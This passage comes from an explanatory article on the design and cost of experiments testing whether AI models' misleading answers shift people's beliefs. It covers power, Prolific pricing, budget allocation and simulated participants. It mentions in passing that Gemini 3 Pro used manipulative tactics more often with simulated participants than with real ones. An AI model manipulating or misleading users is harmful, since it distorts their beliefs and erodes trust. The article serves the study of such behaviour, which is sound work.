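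The recommendation rests mainly on an experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words. People responded 16 milliseconds faster when the computer had briefly flashed a similar string beforehand. Brysbaert and Stevens repeatedly drew smaller experiments from these data to estimate power, the chance of detecting the difference. With 40 people and 40 words, power was 41%. It reached 80% with about 6,000 observations in total, or 3,200 after they transformed the reaction times to reduce noise. The recommended 1,600 observations per condition is half of 3,200, though Brysbaert and Stevens say they would rather plan for 3,000 per condition.

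Within limits, they allow researchers to divide the observations freely between people and stimuli. This works for their data because the effect varied little between words (a standard deviation of 4.5 milliseconds, or 0.28 times the average effect), so the floor was very low.

The rule doesn't apply to beliefs if τ is large compared with the shift. Suppose 3,200 people give one rating each, with 1,600 people per condition. Before the small-sample correction, the smallest detectable shift is 6.1 points with four questions, 3.5 with 20 and 2.7 with 100. Researchers therefore have to plan the number of questions separately from the number of ratings.

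Brysbaert and Stevens also warn against adding conditions without adding observations. In their data, 40 people and 78 words gave a power of 80% with two conditions. Adding a third condition with an intermediate effect lowered the power to 75%, and increasing the number of words to 117 raised it to 83%. A study of misleading answers would have the same problem if it added a mildly misleading version of each answer without recruiting more readers, because fewer people would read the honest and the most misleading versions.

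## What the studies cost and what could lower the cost

Researchers can reach the same precision with more questions and fewer participants, or the reverse, so the cheapest design depends on how much each question and each participant costs.

### What each participant costs

According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers who use the online recruitment platform must pay participants at least £6 or $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends £9 or $12. Prolific charges academics and non-profits a fee of one third of that pay, and companies 42.857%. At the recommended rate, a five-minute survey costs a university 75p in pay and 25p in fees, or £1 per person. Researchers may also owe value-added tax on the fee. Connect, a similar platform, charges academics and non-profits 25% and others 40%, according to CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing*.

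Five minutes is short for an experiment that misleads people, because researchers should correct the false belief afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues ended their sessions with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz about the study's true purpose. If a debrief like this adds two minutes, the price of a five-minute survey rises from £1 to £1.40. Researchers can't save money by underestimating the time, since Prolific calculates hourly pay from the median time participants actually took.

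Bonuses can cost more than the survey itself. In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues promised each participant £3, $3 or ₹180, depending on the country, some of which they could donate. In the finance experiments, they offered an additional £1, $1 or ₹180 to keep or invest. The bonuses meant that participants were making decisions about real money. Prolific charges its fee on bonuses too, so a university would pay £4 for a £3 bonus.

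| Session | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | £1.00 | £1.07 |
| 7 minutes | £1.40 | £1.50 |
| 25 minutes | £5.00 | £5.36 |
| 25 minutes and a £3 bonus | £9.00 | £9.64 |

Researchers also pay for data they can't use. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lets researchers exclude people who score too low on one of the study's own measures, but requires researchers to pay them. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* lets researchers refuse payment for inattention, but in a study of five minutes or more the person must have failed at least two checks. People who misunderstand the instructions should withdraw instead, and researchers pay nothing for withdrawals. According to Prolific, people ruled out by a screening question receive at least 10p. If researchers pay each person £1 and exclude a tenth of them, each usable participant costs £1.11.

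The timing of exclusions also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues placed their attention check just before they assigned people to messages, so the messages couldn't influence who failed it. Afterwards only 188 people dropped out, and 25,982 finished. At the running example's price of £1 each, those who finished and the 2,325 people in the pilot study would cost about £28,300. This is an estimate, not the study's actual budget.

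### What each question costs

Each question requires someone to define the false claim, obtain a misleading and an honest answer, check the facts in both, and confirm that the answers differ only as intended. The calculations below assume £25 per question, which would cover an hour of a research assistant's time at £20 and five raters at £1 each. Medical or legal questions may need an expert and cost several times as much.

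Automated checks cost money to validate. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to detect manipulative tactics, but first had to check its accuracy. They collected 5,401 annotations of 499 model responses, mostly from crowd-workers, and added judgments from experts and their own team. At half a minute each, that many annotations would cost about £540 on Prolific. A team that tests 20 questions might do better to check every answer by hand.

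### Why a large sample is rarely representative

The participants in the political persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues were disproportionately liberal, Democratic and female. The researchers say the sample size they needed "rendered a nationally-representative sample infeasible". They argue that this skew would most likely inflate the effects of all messages equally, and cite earlier work in which convenience samples gave similar results to representative ones.

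The main obstacle is the number of available people. Prolific charges nothing extra for representative samples, but it limits those matched to the population on age, sex and ethnicity to 5,000 people in the United Kingdom and 4,500 in the United States. It offers none in other countries and advises against combining several samples to get around the limits.

With 4,500 people who each read one answer, no number of questions would make a 2-point shift detectable in the running example. The participants alone contribute 2,500/4,500 = 0.56 to the variance, and detecting the shift requires a total of at most 0.51. Prolific allows up to 8,000 people in a US sample that matches the population on age, sex and political affiliation, and that many would be enough with about 80 questions. The study would also fit within the lower limits if each person judged several questions.

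### The cheapest split between questions and participants

If each question costs c_Q and each participant costs c_N, a study with m questions and N participants needs a budget of B = c_Q × m + c_N × N. The variance of the average shift is still τ²/m + 4σ²/N.

One more question lowers the variance by about τ²/m², so a pound spent on questions lowers it by τ²/(c_Q m²). A pound spent on participants lowers it by 4σ²/(c_N N²). If one of these amounts is larger, moving money there improves the study at no extra cost. At the cheapest split they are equal, which gives

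N/m = (2σ/τ) × √(c_Q/c_N).

At £25 per question and £1 per participant, the ratio is 12.5 × 5 = 62.5 participants per question, or about 31 readers per answer, whatever the budget. Substituting this ratio into the formulas for cost and variance gives the limit on what a budget can detect:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × (τ√c_Q + 2σ√c_N) / √B.

In the running example, the smallest detectable shift is 2.8 × (20 + 50)/√B, or 196/√B points, where B is the budget in pounds. Detecting a 2-point shift requires √B to be 98, so the study costs about £9,600, which covers 110 questions and about 6,900 participants. Detecting a shift half as large costs four times as much, because the budget is under a square root.

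| Shift | Questions | Participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18 | 1,100 | £1,500 |
| 3 points | 49 | 3,000 | £4,300 |
| 2 points | 110 | 6,900 | £9,600 |
| 1 point | 440 | 27,400 | £38,400 |
| 0.5 points | 1,760 | 109,800 | £153,700 |

The formula treats τ as known. This hardly matters with 110 questions, but with 18, correcting for the small sample adds about an eighth to the cost. The correction also makes extra questions more worthwhile in very small studies. The running example uses four questions and 400 people and costs £500. For the same money, eight questions and 300 people would lower the smallest detectable shift from 13.6 to 10.5 points.

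Researchers who don't know τ or the exact prices can still come close to the minimum cost if they use enough questions. The next table shows the minimum cost of detecting a 2-point shift with different numbers of questions.

| Questions | Participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22,700 | £23,700 |
| 60 | 10,300 | £11,800 |
| 80 | 8,100 | £10,100 |
| 110 | 6,900 | £9,600 |
| 200 | 5,800 | £10,800 |
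| 300 | 5,500 | £13,000 |

The cost rises by about £1,200 with nearly twice as many questions as the cheapest design, and more than doubles with about a third as many. If each question cost £100 instead of £25, the cheapest design would have 71 questions and 8,800 people, and the total cost would rise by about two thirds, to £15,900.

### Dialogues, several models and several countries

A 25-minute conversation costs £5 per person. At that price, the formula gives 207 questions and 5,800 people to detect a 2-point shift, at a total cost of £34,000. Adding a £3 bonus raises the total to £56,600. When participants cost more, extra questions are better value for money, so the best number of questions nearly doubles.

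The £34,000 estimate is probably a little too high because it uses the τ of 4 points for fixed texts. In dialogues, τ includes only differences between questions. With a τ of 2.3 points, which Hackenburg and colleagues found between political issues, the cost would be about £30,000.

Researchers can save more by having only the misled group talk to a model while the comparison group reads for five minutes. With 2,200 people in dialogues, 4,900 readers and 158 questions, the study costs about £20,000. But the result then combines the effect of misleading content with the effect of having a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues compared dialogues with static cards, so their results include both effects.

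Testing five models in separate studies costs five times as much as testing one. Using the same comparison group for all the models lowers the cost. For k models, the cost is lowest when the comparison group is √k times as large as each model's group. With five models and five-minute surveys, that means 2,500 people per model and 5,500 in the comparison group, or about 18,000 in total, instead of 34,300 for separate studies. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned 20% of their participants to a control group shared by 24 models. The rule gives 17% for 24 models with groups of equal size.

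If the members of a shared comparison group happen to be unusually skeptical, every model will look more misleading than it is. The models' rankings aren't affected, because each model is compared with the same group.

| Design | Five-minute surveys | 25-minute dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one country | £9,600 | £34,000 |
| Five models, one country, separate comparison groups | £48,000 | £170,000 |
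| Five models, one country, shared comparison group | £31,700 | £101,000 |
| Five models, three countries, shared within each country | £95,000 | £304,000 |

The last row assumes that each country needs its own questions and that pay rates are the same everywhere. Translation would raise the cost, while lower local pay would reduce it. Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between India and the other two countries, so researchers can't safely save money by testing one country and generalizing to the rest.

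### Repeating the study for each release

Researchers need to repeat the study for each new version of a model because the old results don't cover its new answers. They can reuse the questions and the honest answers. If these account for £10 of the £25 per question, reusing them saves £1,100, and each repeat costs about £8,500, most of it for participants. Testing four releases a year would then cost about £35,000.

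Reusing the first comparison group as well would save another £3,400 per release, but the difference between that group and the new readers would then include any changes between the studies. A news story can make a claim more plausible in that time, and the people on the platform change too. Reused questions may enter the training data of later models if researchers publish them, and people who took part before may recognize them. Prolific lets researchers exclude earlier participants, but each repeat then uses up another 6,900 people.

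### Cheaper measurements

An initial belief rating, which Akbulut and colleagues collected in all their experiments, usually costs little compared with what it saves. The rating takes half a minute, which adds 10p per participant. If the initial and final ratings have a correlation of 0.5, including the initial one as a predictor lowers the cost of the 2-point study from £9,600 to £8,400. A correlation of 0.7 lowers it to £6,500. The saving is larger for dialogues, where each participant costs more. A correlation of 0.7 lowers the cost of a dialogue study from £34,000 to about £20,000.

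Asking each person several questions saves money until the extra time costs more than the extra answers save. The next table assumes 60 questions in total, two minutes (40p) for each additional question, and the earlier values for σₑ and ω.

| Questions per person | Participants | Price per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,300 | £1.00 | £11,800 |
| 2 | 3,700 | £1.40 | £6,700 |
| 5 | 1,700 | £2.60 | £6,000 |
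| 10 | 1,070 | £4.60 | £6,400 |
| 20 | 740 | £8.60 | £7,900 |

Two questions per person give most of the saving, and asking 20 costs more than asking two.

Researchers can also stop early if the first results are clear, but they need to state the stopping rule in advance. If they test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, and claim an effect if either test is significant, the false-positive rate is about 8%. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.18 standard errors for both tests restores 5%. The complete study must then be 11% larger to keep 80% power, so its maximum cost is £10,700.

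If the true shift is 2 points, 46% of studies with an early-stopping rule stop halfway, and the average cost is £8,200. If it is 4 points, nearly all stop halfway, at a cost of £5,300. A study of answers that mislead nobody almost always runs to the end and costs more than one without the rule, unless the researchers also plan to stop when the first results are close to zero. Studies that stop early tend to overestimate the shift, as does picking the top answer of 20, because both select results that chance has pushed up.

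If a study may stop early at the halfway point, its first half needs half of the questions as well as half of the people to support a general claim. Stopping early saves nothing on writing questions if all 110 are used from the start, and if only a few are used, the first result is weak evidence about the rest.

### Can language models take the place of readers?

A language model can produce a belief rating for a fraction of a penny. Researchers describe a person to the model, show it the text and ask how that person would respond. If these ratings matched real people's, a study could cover thousands of questions.

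*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tests whether language models can stand in for human participants. It uses an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines, and the other also saw an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". For every human rating, the researchers gave three models the same headline, any label the participant saw, and a short description of the participant. They then analyzed the models' ratings the same way as the human ratings.

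| Source of ratings | Variance explained by seeing labels | Gap between headlines favoring one's own side and the other side | Correlation with human changes across 63 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | about 0 | 0.72 |

All three models reproduced the direction of the labels' effect. GPT-5.2 also came close to the size of the effect, but the two smaller models didn't. The effect was about 0.1 standard deviations for people and 0.9 for Llama. Some of that difference may arise because Llama's ratings varied less, which makes each standard deviation smaller. The researchers set the models to give the same answer every time to the same prompt, whereas two people with the same description often disagree.

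The correlations in the last column are less impressive than they look. They are calculated from average ratings for each combination of headline, political affiliation and label, not from individual ratings. Both people and models can tell from an "Inaccurate" label which way to change their ratings, so a model could achieve a high correlation just by following the labels. A misleading answer contains no such cue, and a model that can identify the claim as false may not react as an uninformed reader would.

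Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. In the largest comparison, of 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be about equally likely whether or not the human study had found the effect, so it would provide almost no evidence about the human result. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects, but that is unlikely to explain a rate as high as 83%.

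Hullman and colleagues use the term "heuristic validation" for showing that a model matches people on some tasks and then using it without human participants on others. They argue that this can't rule out systematic errors on the new tasks, and that it suits exploration better than confirmation. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) likewise warns that success on one set of tasks isn't enough to show that a model will succeed on related ones. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real people, probably because simulated participants behave differently.

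### Simulated readers as a pilot study

Simulated readers may be more useful for finding mistakes before anyone recruits participants. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates 50 simulated people, has them answer a draft questionnaire, and checks their written reasoning for different interpretations of the same question. One questionnaire asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content. Some simulated people answered according to how good they thought they were at recognizing it, so the question mixed exposure with ability.

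The simulated answers needn't be accurate for this purpose, because an ambiguous question is a problem no matter who points it out. For the helmet question, such a test might reveal that "protects better" could mean either passing more tests or preventing more injuries. Correcting the wording before the study costs almost nothing and could avoid wasting the ratings of every participant who reads the question.

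Hazra and colleagues report that simulation produced more new and useful criticisms of study designs than human pilot studies did, for a similar or smaller budget. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own designs found it helpful. Neither finding establishes that revising a study in response to these criticisms makes its results more accurate.

Researchers could also use simulated readers to flag suspicious answers in a large collection, then oversample those answers in the experiment with people.

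### Correcting predictions with human data

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes a way to use simulated ratings in the main study without assuming they are accurate. The design treats human participants as the gold standard and the model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". It builds on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a small set of human responses to correct a large set of predictions.

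For one misleading answer, it could work as follows:

1. 200 people read the answer. Their average rating is 58.
2. A language model predicts a rating for each of these 200 people from their descriptions. Its predictions average 64.
3. The model predicts ratings for 20,000 other descriptions drawn from the same population. These average 61.
4. The model therefore expects these 200 people to be more credulous than the population by 3 points. If the human data show that each extra predicted point goes with half a point in the actual ratings, the researcher subtracts 1.5 points. The corrected average is 56.5.

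If the model's predictions were 10 points too high for everyone, the averages in steps 2 and 3 would both rise by 10, and the correction would stay the same. The method can therefore work with a biased model, but the people and the additional descriptions must come from the same population.

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings among people who read the same answer. The predictions account for a share ρ² of the variance in these ratings. If the predictions far outnumber the participants, the correction removes this share of the participant term in the variance formula, leaving about 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N. The next table shows the effect on the 2-point study, ignoring the small cost of the predictions.

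| ρ | Variance remaining | Participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6,900 | £9,600 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 6,300 | £9,000 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5,400 | £7,900 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 3,900 | £6,100 |

Only a high correlation saves much money. The correlation of 0.86 that Hoq and Weninger found for GPT-5.2 can't be used here because it is based on averages, which remove most of the differences between individuals. If the differences between their 63 combinations made up 10% of the variance in individual changes, and the model could predict nothing else, its correlation with individuals would be 0.86 × √0.1 = 0.27. Hullman and colleagues caution that the gains may be modest when human responses vary a lot.

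The same formula applies as for an initial belief rating, but the two savings overlap. A person's first rating is likely to predict their second better than a model's guess based on age, education and politics. Once the analysis includes the first rating, the model's predictions help only if they contain information that the rating doesn't.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning studies that combine data from people with model predictions. These reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions are uninformative, so a bad model shouldn't make a large, well-planned study much worse. Researchers who count predictions as if they were people overestimate their study's statistical power. The free software package *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers seven ways to estimate an effect from the combined data and can calculate how to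 divide a budget between people and predictions.

### More questions for the same number of people

The design may help more with questions than with participants. Researchers could test 100 questions on people, have a model predict the belief shift for those 100 and for 5,000 others from the same list, and correct the average as before. If the predicted and true shifts correlate at 0.7 across questions, the item term falls from τ²/m to about 0.51τ²/m. The minimum number of tested questions for a 2-point shift would drop from 32 to 16, and the cheapest design would test 72 questions instead of 110.

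The relevant correlation here is between averages, which models seem to predict better than they predict individuals. Two large comparisons described by Hullman and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between simulated and human effects across experiments, although the models overestimated the effects. A consistent overestimate does no harm, because the human data determine how much weight the predictions receive. But these comparisons covered many kinds of experiment, and predicting which of a hundred misleading answers works best is probably harder.

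The untested questions still cost something, because someone has to obtain an answer to each and, if the claim concerns only misleading answers, check which ones mislead. Researchers must also choose the tested questions at random from the full list. If they test people only on the easy ones, the correction may be wrong for the others.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) considers how to divide a human sample among many survey questions before fieldwork begins. In a study of misleading answers, it would be sensible to assign more readers to the questions whose predictions were least reliable in a pilot study.

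### Objections to the savings

Some estimated savings depend on a model being more accurate than the human data can establish. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes an invented survey with 1,000 people in each of two conditions, which costs $16,000 at $8 per person. The alternative uses 500 people to calibrate the model and 3,246 simulated responses at $0.002 each. It costs $4,006, which is 75% less. The paper treats this alternative as invalid if the model fails its checks.

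The example assumes a bias of only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. If the differences between human ratings and the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with 250 people per condition can estimate the error in the predicted shift with a standard error of 2.2 points. The same 500 people would give that precision without any model, and the original 2,000 would give a standard error of 1.1 points. Most of the saving therefore comes from assuming that the bias is small. The correction used by Broska and colleagues saves less because it doesn't rely on this assumption.

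Hazra and colleagues list other faults in simulated people. The simulated opinions lean towards those of certain groups, descriptions of a group can turn into caricatures, and the spread of opinion can be wrong even when the average looks right. In a study of misleading answers, the simulated reader may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text, especially if both come from the same developer. The human sample can correct the overall average for these faults, but not the result for a group with few people in the sample. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka call replacing people with simulations unreliable and recommend using predictions only as additional measurements within randomized experiments.

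Some participants may also have a chatbot answer for them. Prolific reports that its detection system catches about four in five AI-assisted responses, so if 5% of participants did this, about 1% of the sample would be undetected machine output. This would have little effect on an ordinary average but would make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because the researchers would partly be comparing one language model with another.
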